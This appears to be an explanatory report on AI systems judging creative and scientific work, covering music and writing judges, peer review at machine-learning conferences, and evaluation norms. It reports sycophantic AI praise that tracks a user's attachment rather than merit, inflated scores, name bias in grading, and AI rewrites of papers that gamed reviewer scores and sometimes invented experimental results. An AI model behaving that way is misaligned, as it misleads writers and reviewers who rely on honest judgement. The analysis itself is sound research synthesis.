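It is harder to say what counts as a mistake in art. The best example is probably the metrical faults that AI judges missed in the Tang-style poems described earlier. According to *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, the judges' scores were most consistent on prosody, which could have been mistaken for reliability. A poet who asked a second chatbot would probably have been falsely reassured.

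### Songs and music videos

AI judges agree much less about music. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 K-pop girl groups. Audio models compared pairs of songs by the same group, across 373 songs, without being given titles or popularity data. Other models compared 278 of the music videos with the sound off.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the judges produce the same ranking. Its value under pure chance depends on the number of judges, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. If m judges rank the same works, the average correlation between two of them is

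r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The ranges in the table run from the group with the least agreement to the group with the most.

| | Judges | W | Average correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 6 | 0.137 to 0.427 | −0.04 to 0.31 |
| Music videos | 28 | 0.470 to 0.769 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

For some groups, the audio models agreed no more than chance would predict. Their preferences may differ, or they may process music poorly. The 28 video judges include several sizes of the same models, which probably raises their agreement, but models from different developers also agreed strongly. This evidence suggests that AI advice would narrow the look of music videos more than the sound of songs. All of these were fairly small open models, and better audio models could agree more.

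AI judges also vary a good deal in how much weight they give unique content, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), so an unusual novel might do well with one chatbot and badly with another. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five AI judges scored creative writing by a small model. They took opposite sides in only 2.9% to 8.4% of comparisons of quality and 1.5% to 6.1% of comparisons of novelty. But Gemini agreed only weakly with the four OpenAI judges about how diverse a set of answers was, and it gave higher scores for diversity. Judges that mostly agree on quality and novelty may therefore disagree about whether writing is becoming more alike.

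In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), fourteen models picked the piece of writing that people preferred only 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most did much better in some genres than in others. A judge this close to guessing could still strongly favor some kinds of writing, as the judge of the paired stories did, but its choices would have little to do with what readers want.

### Designers who repeat what got five stars

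A shared taste affects culture only if creators respond to it. The most detailed evidence that they do comes from company logo design contests. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied 122 of them on an online platform. The average contest lasted eight days, offered $250 to a single winner and drew 96 designs from 33 designers. Clients could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest, and fewer than 4% of rated designs got five.

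Gross used image-matching software to score how similar each new logo was to the designer's own earlier ones, from 0 to 1. Two logos that shared little more than a circular frame scored 0.31, and two that differed mostly in their lettering scored 0.71. Designers with a five-star rating made logos that were 0.36 closer to their best earlier work than designers with only low ratings or none did. The first five-star rating had the largest effect, raising similarity by about 0.9, so the next logo was almost a copy. Four stars raised it by only about 0.1, and two stars had no effect.

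Clients rated designs at unpredictable times, so Gross could check how designers treated work that would later get a high rating. They copied it no more than their other work at first, and started copying it only after they saw its star rating. This suggests that they were responding to the rating rather than repeating their best ideas anyway.

A rival with five stars cut these effects by about half. Gross explains this with a simple model in which

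chance of winning = strength of own designs / (strength of own designs + strength of rivals' designs)

Suppose a designer's first logo has a strength of 1. A variation on it adds another 1, while a new idea has a 30% chance of adding 4 and a 70% chance of adding only 0.25. If the rivals' designs have a total strength of 1, she wins 67% of the time with the variation and 64% with the new idea. If they total 10, her chances are 17% and 18%. Someone who is already ahead has a lot to lose by experimenting, but someone who is behind needs a big success. (If the competition is too strong, either choice is hardly worth the effort, and Gross found that many designers gave up.)

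The designers could see how many high ratings their rivals had received, but a novelist can't see what a chatbot tells other novelists. Designers copied themselves most when they had five stars and could see no strong rival, and private praise therefore puts a novelist in a similar position.

When professional designers judged the five-star logos on a longer scale, they rated originals higher on average than variations, though they disagreed more about the originals.

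### Awards given at random

The logo ratings gave designers accurate information about what the client wanted, so repeating a successful design was sensible. Flattery doesn't depend on merit, so an experiment on Reddit is a closer comparison. In *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2019) bought about 900 Reddit Gold awards, which users give to posts they admire, and gave them anonymously to random posts over two months.

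The winners became 6.6% more likely to post again, and their posts were 95.3% longer on average. Their later posts also became more similar to the one that had won, even though the praise carried no information about quality.

The published version, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The awards had the strongest effects on newcomers, whose posts tend to be more novel than those of established members. Because the awards made newcomers post more, Reddit gained more novel writing overall, even though each winner became a little more repetitive. AI flattery that keeps beginners writing could have the same mixed result.

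Recognition can also make people more adventurous. *Novelty in Content Creation* (Huang, Kaul and Narayanan, 2023) reports a similar randomised experiment on a social network for digital art. Artists who received recognition then made work more novel than both the recognised piece and their earlier work. It is unclear why artists and Reddit users reacted so differently. Perhaps artists take recognition as a reason to trust themselves, while Reddit users take it as a hint about what others want to read.

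Negro, Kovács and Carroll found in 2022 that Grammy winners' later albums became more distinct from other artists' music, while losing nominees' albums became more similar to it. Grammys aren't awarded at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. A likely reason for the difference is that a Grammy gives a musician more power to resist a record label. A chatbot's praise doesn't give a songwriter that power, so it may not free them to make more distinctive music.

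### Repeating oneself and copying others

Most of these studies measured how much people repeated their own work, not how similar their work became to other people's. If a thousand novelists each keep rewriting one of their own books, readers still have a thousand kinds of book to choose from. In Gross's contests, even the tenth of designs most similar to a top-rated rival's had a similarity score of only about 0.27 or more, compared with about 0.75 for designs closest to the designer's own earlier work. The platform banned copying, and designers couldn't see which of their rivals' logos had high ratings.

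Creators will converge only if they are all praised according to the same taste. Suppose 1,000 writers each have two drafts that differ in the way the paired stories did, and each publishes the one their adviser prefers. If they ask readers like the seven students, about 552 will publish one kind of story and 448 the other. If they ask the AI judge, the numbers will be 983 and 17. The chance that two randomly chosen published stories are of different kinds falls from 49% to 3%.

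That is an extreme case, because few writers follow all of an adviser's suggestions. Many also show a chatbot only one draft, so they can't tell from a score of 9.0 that a more unusual version would have scored 8.6. Gatekeepers compare works, so a shared AI taste would probably narrow culture faster through agents who use AI to sort manuscripts than through private feedback to writers.

### Could flattery protect variety?

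If the adviser praises both drafts equally, the writers publish whichever they like, and variety survives. Completely indiscriminate flattery is therefore better for variety than an honest judge with a single taste. It may even encourage experiments, because it removes the risk that a new idea will score worse, which the designers with five stars had reason to fear.

This works only if authors realise that the chatbot praises everything. The Reddit users didn't know that their awards were random, and they repeated themselves. Flattery would also remove useful guidance. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2016) found that feedback in about 4,000 logo contests led fewer people to continue but improved the later designs. An adviser who praises everything would probably keep more people designing but teach them less.

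Some AI systems seem to like nearly everything. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) asked models to answer a music survey as if they were ordinary people, and the simulated people liked far more genres than real people do. OpenAI's model overestimated the popularity of 10 of the 17 genres, Anthropic's of 13 and DeepSeek's of 14. DeepSeek's model overestimated the popularity of gospel by 62 percentage points. But an AI can approve of every genre and still prefer one kind of song within each. The AI judge of short stories described earlier, for example, was generous to almost everything but still favoured detail.

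Flattery can also protect variety by following each author's own taste, as chatbots' feedback tended to do in the tests described earlier. A horror writer and a minimalist poet who like their own work would both hear that it was good, and neither would start writing more like the other. A less sycophantic chatbot would give them more honest feedback, but if it consistently favoured a narrow range of styles, it could make their work more alike.

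An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign songwriters to receive equal praise for every song, verdicts from one AI judge, verdicts from judges with different tastes, or no feedback. Over several songs in a row, they would measure how similar each new song was to the writer's earlier songs and to everyone else's. If praise makes people cautious, the songwriters who got equal praise should repeat themselves without becoming more like each other. If a shared taste is the problem, songs should become more alike across the group with one AI judge but not across the group with several.

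## What has happened where AI already judges work at scale?

Scientific peer review is the best-documented case of AI judging work at scale. When researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, other researchers comment on it and recommend whether to accept it. Many of these reviewers now use chatbots. Reviewing is partly a matter of taste, because reviewers decide whether a result is interesting, but they also judge whether it is valid, which doesn't apply to creative work such as songs. Some conferences publish every score, even for rejected papers, while literary agents keep their verdicts private.

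The chatbot's user is the reviewer, not the paper's author, so if AI scores for papers run high, politeness to the user can't fully explain it. The same was true of the AI judge of short stories described earlier.

Most of the evidence comes from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences. Several reviewers score each paper, then a senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision.

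### Did AI help papers get accepted?

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 17.4% of them. It flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT existed, which must have been false alarms. After correcting for these, the researchers concluded that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews. Nearly half of all papers received at least one such review.

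When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. On average it was 0.14 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10.

To find out whether this affected decisions, the researchers looked for a match for each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review. The matching paper had to have the same number of reviews, all of them human, and the same scores from all but one reviewer. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted 8 could match one with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. If several papers qualified, the researchers chose the one with the most similar abstract and reviews.

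Papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than matched papers without one. Among borderline papers, whose other reviewers gave an average score from 5 to just under 6, the gap was 4.9 points, or roughly 78.5% accepted compared with 73.6%.

This evidence is fairly weak. Twins had similar scores but often covered different topics, and only about a fifth of the pairs shared a keyword. A small hidden difference could also undo the borderline result. It would lose statistical significance if something about the papers made one twin 52% likely, instead of 50%, to be the one with the AI-assisted review. And of seven groups of papers, sorted by their other scores, only the borderline group showed a clear effect. If AI made no difference, at least one of seven independent groups would show an effect this strong about one time in six. (Borderline papers are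 where an effect is most likely, though, so this result is less suspicious than a clear effect in some other group would be.)

The higher scores also don't easily explain the full 4.9-percentage-point rise in acceptance. Papers had about four reviews each, so an extra 0.14 points from one reviewer raises the average by only 0.035. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed ICLR decisions from 2024 and 2025, and its estimates imply that each extra point in the average score multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28. An extra 0.035 points would then raise a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 73.6% to about 76%, less than half of the reported rise. The rest may be chance, or AI-assisted reviews may have argued more persuasively.

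### A randomised experiment

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which avoided the need to find matched pairs for comparison. For 16,877 papers, the authors agreed that reviewers could use AI to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. The researchers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to reviewers who weren't allowed to use AI at all.

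The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The researchers also randomly assigned reviewers to one rule or the other and compared their scores on 940 papers with reviews from both groups. The averages differed by 0.002 points.

This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that AI help inflates scores, but many reviewers broke its rules. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using it in forbidden ways. A detection program classed only 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the group under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the other group. The experiment therefore compared two groups that both used AI a good deal, one somewhat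 more than the other.

The difference in AI use was so small that the experiment could easily have missed an effect like the one at ICLR 2024. If AI involvement adds 0.14 points to a review's score, a 12.8-percentage-point difference in AI use would change the group's average by about 0.02 points, which is less than the second comparison's margin of error of about 0.07 points.

NeurIPS (2026) has designed a more direct test, in which participating reviewers work either alone or with a chatbot built into the reviewing site.

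### Are AI scores too high or too close together?

Studies differ on whether AI reviewers working alone score papers more generously than people do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had two models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and both scored them far higher than people did. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, tested three older, smaller models in 2025 and mostly found the opposite. The table gives their results for ICLR papers, on a scale of 1 to 10.

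| Study | AI reviewer | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 5.53 | 5.70 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 | 5.70 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 | 5.70 |

The human averages differ partly because half of the papers in the older study had been successful, while the newer study used a random sample. Both teams told the AI to be strict. Baumann and colleagues even asked for "incredibly high standards", and GPT-5.1 still gave an average of 7.3. An editor can't assume that telling a chatbot to be tough will make it tough.

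The scores in the older study were low rather than inflated, but they were no more useful because they bunched together. Bonifazi and colleagues ran 24 tests of whether a model scored accepted papers differently from rejected ones, and found no clear difference in 15 of them. Human scores separated the two groups every time.

When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to review papers from the 2025 conferences, it scored nearly all the ICLR papers between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. Real reviewers who used AI corrected much of this compression, although they still gave more middling scores than other reviewers. The AI help mainly benefited weak papers, because reviewers who used it gave an extra 0.4 to 0.5 points to papers that another reviewer had rated 3 or lower but were no more generous to good ones.

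GPT-4o was strict in a different role. When the researchers gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide as an area chair would, it accepted 44. The real area chairs had accepted 107, including all 44 of those. A publisher might likewise find that the same model gives manuscripts generous scores but recommends buying very few of them.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) report that newer models can tell accepted papers from rejected ones. They tested three models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026, which selects its best papers for talks and the other accepted papers for posters. The table shows median scores.

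| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

None of the models reliably scored the best papers above the merely good ones. Human reviewers had an unfair advantage because their scores helped decide which papers earned a talk. Still, this weakness could matter more in publishing than in science, because a conference accepts thousands of papers, while a publisher makes much of its money from a few hits and needs to tell an outstanding novel from a competent one.

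Gemini's median score for rejected papers was the same as the other two models' median for accepted ones, so comparing scores from different chatbots can mislead an author.

### Why more AI reviewers add little

In Baumann and colleagues' test on 60 papers, an AI reviewer agreed with a person about as well as another person did. AI and human scores had a correlation of 0.15, while the scores of two people reviewing the same paper had a correlation of 0.14. The two AI models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other.

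The difference appears when a conference averages several reviews. Suppose the aim is to predict the human consensus, meaning the average score that a paper would get from an unlimited number of people. If c is one reviewer's correlation with that consensus and r is the correlation between two reviewers, the average of n reviewers has a correlation with the consensus of

c × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

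For people, c is √0.14, or 0.37. For AI it is 0.15/0.37, or about 0.40. The table applies the formula to larger groups.

| Number of reviewers | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

A single AI reviewer looks slightly better than a single person, but four people do better than any number of AI reviewers because people's individual quirks mostly cancel out, while AI reviewers share many of theirs. These comparisons are rough because they come from only 60 papers. They also depend on taking the human consensus as correct, although people can share mistakes too.

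The full ICLR 2026 data suggest the same thing. Baumann and colleagues analysed all 75,800 reviews, of which a detection program labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. The labels seem fairly reliable, since the program had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that paper authors alleged were AI-written.

The researchers used AUC to compare how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

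Part of that gap probably comes from averaging, since there were far more human reviews. When the researchers kept only papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751. Area chairs had also read the reviews before deciding and may have ignored any that looked AI-written. The AI scores would then predict their decisions badly even if the scores were good judgements.

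A purpose-built system may do better. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers and reports an AUC of 0.78 for its AI scores against human experts' decisions.

### Revising to please the judge

AI judges can also change the work itself. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite the 60 papers in response to AI reviews, without doing any new research. The changes were mostly cosmetic, but AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The rewritten papers also became more similar to each other. The rewriting made a few papers worse, for instance by adding results from an experiment that never took place.

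Authors can do the same thing without meaning to. On AiraXiv, resubmitted papers generally scored higher than first versions, which *AiraXiv* takes as a sign that authors used the feedback well. That may be true, but the AI scores can't distinguish a better paper from one that merely suits the AI's taste. A novelist whose chatbot score rises from 7 to 9 over three drafts would likewise need a human reader to tell whether the book had improved.

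AI-assisted reviews don't seem to favour papers for being AI-assisted. Sharma and colleagues initially found that AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers only 0.25 points higher. But AI-assisted papers were often weak, and AI-assisted reviews generally scored weak papers higher than human reviews did. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the gaps were 0.34 and 0.24 points, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

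### The comments may be better than the scores

AI does much better at the written criticism in a review. The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research.

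But the respondents also saw faults, and the top three were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity (Li, 2026, *Is AI review better than human review?*). The first resembles the earlier finding that AI advice on stories tends to miss the most serious problem. AI reviews can also be generic. In Baumann and colleagues' test, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

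In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Li objects that they used ChatGPT to judge the reviews, which is a problem if AI models make similar judgments. King and Worthington also asked former editors to judge them, but Li doubts that editors can assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers do.

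Other comparisons of human and AI reviews conflict. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

Comments and scores can differ in quality because they serve different purposes. An author who is told that chapter four contradicts chapter two can check the claim and ignore it if it is wrong, but a score of 8 gives the author no specific claim to check.

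### Do agents, studios and festivals use AI judges?

Much less is known about cultural gatekeepers. Neither Bernoff's survey nor the Australian Writers' Guild's warning shows that these gatekeepers use AI to choose works, let alone which works it has helped or held back. Even if AI screening were common, its effects would be hard to measure because agents, unlike ICLR, don't publish reviews of the works they reject.

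The peer review figures can still illustrate what might happen in publishing. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 novels and would sign ten of them if she read them all, but she reads only the 100 with the highest scores. If she picked 100 at random, she would find one of the ten on average. If the scores were as accurate as the AI reviews at ICLR 2026 (an AUC of 0.710) and followed bell curves, she would find about three. If they were as accurate as the human scores (0.822), she would find about five.

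AI screening would therefore be useful to an agent who can't read everything, but each of the ten novels would have a 70% chance of going unread. If the novelists then tried three more agents who used the same AI in the same way, the same seven would fail again. If the four agents instead used equally accurate AIs that made unrelated mistakes, seven or eight of the ten novels would reach at least one agent's desk. Real AI judges would probably fall in between, because different models share some of their mistakes but not all.

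## Which evaluation norms would reduce the harm?

No single rule would fix all of these problems. Telling a chatbot to be strict may lower its scores, but an agent who screens with it will still miss the same good novels if the chatbot ranks them too low. The remedy, and who has to adopt it, depends on the fault. Writers can deal with much of the inflation themselves, but only gatekeepers and shops can do much about shared error and herding.

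### Ask for a choice instead of a score

A judge who has to pick the better of two stories can't inflate both, so comparison removes inflation. It can also produce a decision when a judge's scores bunch together. For example, GPT-4o gave nearly all the ICLR papers similar scores, but it was selective and chose well when it had to accept or reject them.

Comparison can't supply information that the judge lacks. The fourteen models described earlier compared pieces of writing, and they still did little better than chance at picking the ones people preferred. A songwriter who asks which of two demos is better will get a clear answer, but it may be little more accurate than chance. Comparison is easy for anyone with two drafts, but a writer with only one needs something to compare it with, such as a published story of the same kind.

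### Check the judge on work you already understand

A rubric defines what each score means for a judge. OpenAI uses short rubrics to grade its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with a note on what a good reply must do. An AI grader scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the median is the final score. To check a rubric, the team writes sample replies, has people label them as good or bad, and sees whether the grader agrees. The team found that rubrics made the grading more accurate "at a small additional human cost".

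Their rubrics cover things that are easy to check, such as whether a bot limited to single haiku wrote exactly one. It is much harder to define what makes an ending moving. The AI judges of story plots described earlier had a written scale and still misjudged originality.

The checking procedure is more useful to writers and prize organizers than the rubrics. An author can take ten good pages, damage a copy of each by cutting a vital line or muddling the order of events, and ask a chatbot which version is better. A chatbot that was guessing would have only about a 1% chance of picking the original in nine or more of the ten pairs. This test would catch a chatbot that praises everything equally, but passing it shows only that the chatbot notices obvious damage.

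### Hide the author's hopes

Chatbots adjust their feedback to fit what users say about their attachment to a piece, as the tests with GPT-5.4-mini showed. The simplest protection is for users not to say who wrote the piece or whether they like it.

Hiding an author's credentials probably matters less than hiding their hopes for the work, since credentials had little effect on models' praise outside reasoning subjects such as maths. Even in those subjects, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude praised about 68% of the least able users and 51% of the most able, while GPT-5.4 praised both groups at similar rates.

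Prize juries have a different reason to remove names, which is fairness between entrants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example of a model scoring a proof 5 out of 5 when the student is called Mike and 4.5 when she is called Maria. OpenAI counts the second score as a violation. A jury could run the same check on an AI judge by submitting a few stories twice under different names.

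Anonymity makes some feedback less useful, because a beginner and a professional might need different advice about the same flat dialogue.

### Keep assessment apart from encouragement

Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the question "What do you think?" may have increased excessive praise in their tests by leading models to treat it as a request for reassurance. When asked this question, Claude gave slightly less praise overall, but more of its replies contained excessive praise, so counting compliments is a poor way to measure flattery.

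The experiment compared asking for an opinion with not asking for one, so it can't show which question works best. "Where would a reader stop, and why?" seems better than "What do you think?", because praise doesn't answer it, but this is a guess.

Most of the praise in those tests, fair or excessive, was for what the user had produced rather than for the user's talent or effort. Asking a chatbot not to flatter you personally would therefore miss most of the problem. A chatbot could also stop judging the work and still encourage the person. For example, it could tell a writer "You've cut 4,000 words since March," which can keep her going without saying anything false about her book.

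The order of praise and criticism may also matter. In the cover-letter study, a positive summary made the critique easier to accept but also made people overrate their revisions. It would be safer for writers to get the criticism first, revise, and save the encouragement for when they decide whether to keep writing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Writers wouldn't need most of these precautions if chatbots were candid by default, which developers say they want. The *Model Spec* says that a model asked to critique someone's work should act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". It also rules out white lies. OpenAI has since revised the document, in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule on flattery.

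The rule is milder than it sounds, because OpenAI's example requires the model to mention a checkable flaw but allows it to be very generous about everything else. In the example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The approved reply calls it "a unique and evocative moment", suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it doesn't follow the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rejected reply contains about as much praise, and its stated fault is that it doesn't mention the syllable pattern.

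The rule is also only a default. Users can override it, as can companies that build products on OpenAI's models. A writing app could tell the model to be kinder without its customers knowing.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to consider users' long-term interests. It says that people often see flattery "as corrosive" and moralizing "as disrespectful". It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", but distinguishes people who want to improve their own skills from those who just want a job done. By that standard, a novelist who wants to become a better writer should get different help from someone who just needs a wedding speech. It would help for her to state that goal, since the document also warns against reading too much into requests. Someone who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow hasn't asked whether the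 essay is worth publishing.

### Do the models follow these rules?

OpenAI's models follow the *Model Spec* fairly well overall, according to Guo and Wolfe's tests.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These figures cover the whole document, from safety to style, so a model could score 87% overall and still give poets flattering feedback. The 596 prompts test 225 separate points, an average of fewer than three prompts each, which is too few to judge how well a model follows any one rule. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, and it may have the same blind spots as the models it graded. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how often each situation comes up in real use.

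Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes an Anthropic study of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether praise was in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These conversations weren't about manuscripts, but they fit the pattern in which flattery is most common where nobody can look up the right answer. An average across all subjects therefore probably understates the problem for novelists.

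It would help if developers published separate results for feedback on creative work, including how much a model's praise rises when the work improves. A low rate of excessive praise would not be enough, since a model could achieve it by praising nothing.

### One AI judge may help, but ten may not

None of this removes the errors that judges share. To reduce those, a panel needs judges who make different mistakes, and the peer review figures in the last section can help us choose them. The table uses the correlations from the test on 60 papers to estimate how well a mixed panel's equally weighted average score would match the human consensus.

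| Panel | Correlation with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| 3 people | 0.57 |
| 4 people | 0.63 |
| 3 people and 1 AI | 0.64 |
| 3 people and 2 AIs | 0.66 |
| 3 people and 3 AIs | 0.66 |
| 3 people and 10 AIs | 0.63 |
| 6 people | 0.70 |

Adding one AI judge to a panel of three people helps about as much as adding a fourth person. A second AI helps a little, and a third adds almost nothing. By the tenth, the AIs outvote the people and the panel gets worse. The exact numbers are only a guide, but the pattern would hold wherever AI judges agree with each other much more than people do.

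Using models from different companies therefore protects less than it seems to. Adding human jurors costs more but protects better against narrow taste, because people disagree about what they want from a story. Averaging their scores can remove that advantage. A story that all five jurors score 7 beats one they score 10, 10, 5, 4 and 4, even though two jurors loved the second. A jury that wants variety could let each juror shortlist one story without anyone else's support.

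Literary agents who screen with AI could also read a random sample of the novels it rejects. In the earlier example, the AI rejected 900 novels, including seven of the ten good ones. An agent who read 50 of those 900 would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the seven. Sampling is a good way to test the AI, though it would recover few good novels. If ten agents each did this and pooled their results, they would expect to find about four good novels among 500 rejects, and could conclude that the AI was missing a lot.

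### What conferences have tried

Machine-learning conferences have some of the clearest rules on AI judging, and prizes and publishers could borrow from them. AAAI-26 kept its AI reviews separate from the human ones and labelled them clearly. The limits on AI at ICML 2026 are a less promising model because so many reviewers broke them, and a prize that bans AI may just lead judges to hide their use of it.

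ICLR 2025 instead gave AI an official role in helping reviewers improve their reviews, not in judging papers. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (Zou and Thakkar) describes a randomised trial in which 22,467 reviews were eligible for AI feedback and 22,364 were not. The AI suggested how to make a review clearer, more informative and more useful to the authors, and automatic checks screened the suggestions before reviewers saw them. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. In blind comparisons, machine-learning researchers thought the feedback had improved the reviews in 89% of cases.

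Acceptance decisions showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The organisers wanted this result, because the AI was supposed to improve the discussion without arguing for or against papers. But it is limited evidence that such feedback can never affect decisions, since nearly three quarters of the reviewers who got it didn't change their reviews. Zou was also one of the conference's organisers, so the study was partly an evaluation of the organisers' own system.

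A publisher could use AI in the same way, to point out when an editor's report calls a novel "slow" without naming a chapter. The author would get better criticism, and the editor would still judge the novel by her own taste.

### Jurors don't need popularity counts, but shoppers do

The remedies for herding differ between jurors and audiences. A juror has to read every entry on her list anyway, so seeing other people's scores first saves her no time and can bias her, as false up-votes biased readers of the news site described earlier. Jurors should record their own judgements before they see anyone else's, which adds almost no work.

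Each juror should also read the manuscripts in a different random order. In the Queen Elisabeth competition, all the judges hear the pianists in the same order, so any advantage from playing late affects all their scores. Drawing the order by lot gives every pianist the same chance of that advantage but doesn't remove it. When jurors read in separate orders, the advantage goes to different manuscripts for different jurors and partly cancels out when their scores are averaged. With five jurors, it shrinks by more than half.

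Shoppers can't try everything, and accurate download counts can lead them to better songs. Hiding the counts would take away that help, but a shop can show them without putting the most downloaded song first.

### A ranking that makes social influence useful

*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea in a simulated Music Lab with 50 songs. It used Krumme and colleagues' model and measured a song's quality by q, the fixed chance that a visitor who plays the song will download it.

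Their "performance ranking" puts the songs in whatever order maximises the expected number of downloads from the next play:

expected downloads = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the visitor plays song i, given the order. Suppose the top slot is twice as noticeable as the one below it. Song A's popularity and title give it a pull of 100, but only 30% of people who play it download it. Song B has a pull of 60, and 60% of people who play it download it. With A on top, 77% of visitors play A, and 100 plays produce about 37 downloads. With B on top, 55% play B, and 100 plays produce about 46.

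The shop has no estimate of q at first, so the researchers started with ten trial plays of each song and then kept updating the estimate with the share of plays that led to downloads. The estimates quickly became accurate.

Abeliuk and colleagues compared performance ranking with ranking by downloads in simulated markets of 20,000 plays each. When the appeal of a song's title was unrelated to the song's quality, performance ranking reliably made the best song the biggest hit, with roughly ten times as many downloads as other songs. Ranking by downloads sometimes left the best song with very few downloads and turned average songs into hits. They explain that ranking by downloads uses popularity twice, in the visible download counts and in the order of the songs, so early luck has too much influence.

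They also proved that, once the shop knows the songs' quality, showing download counts under the performance ranking produces more expected downloads than any policy that hides them. Each download steers later visitors towards that song, which raises expected downloads if the song is better than average and lowers them if it is worse. The performance ranking makes better songs visible enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

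The best song can still lose if its title is bad enough. With two songs, the better one loses despite having the top slot when

v₁A₁q₁ < v₂A₂q₂

where v is the visibility of the slot and A the attractiveness of the title. For example, let the top slot have a visibility of 2 and the other slot 1. If the better song has a q of 0.6 and a title worth 0.2, and its rival has a q of 0.5 and a title worth 0.6, the two sides are 0.24 and 0.30, and the rival wins. In the researchers' worst case, where the best songs had the worst titles, the policy promoted one of the top four songs but not always the best. It still beat ranking by downloads.

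The policy makes success even more unequal than ranking by downloads does, because it concentrates attention on the best song. The simulation also assumes everyone has the same taste, so it can't represent a song that only a few people love. A shop that used the policy on real audiences might sell more while showing people fewer songs that suit minority tastes.

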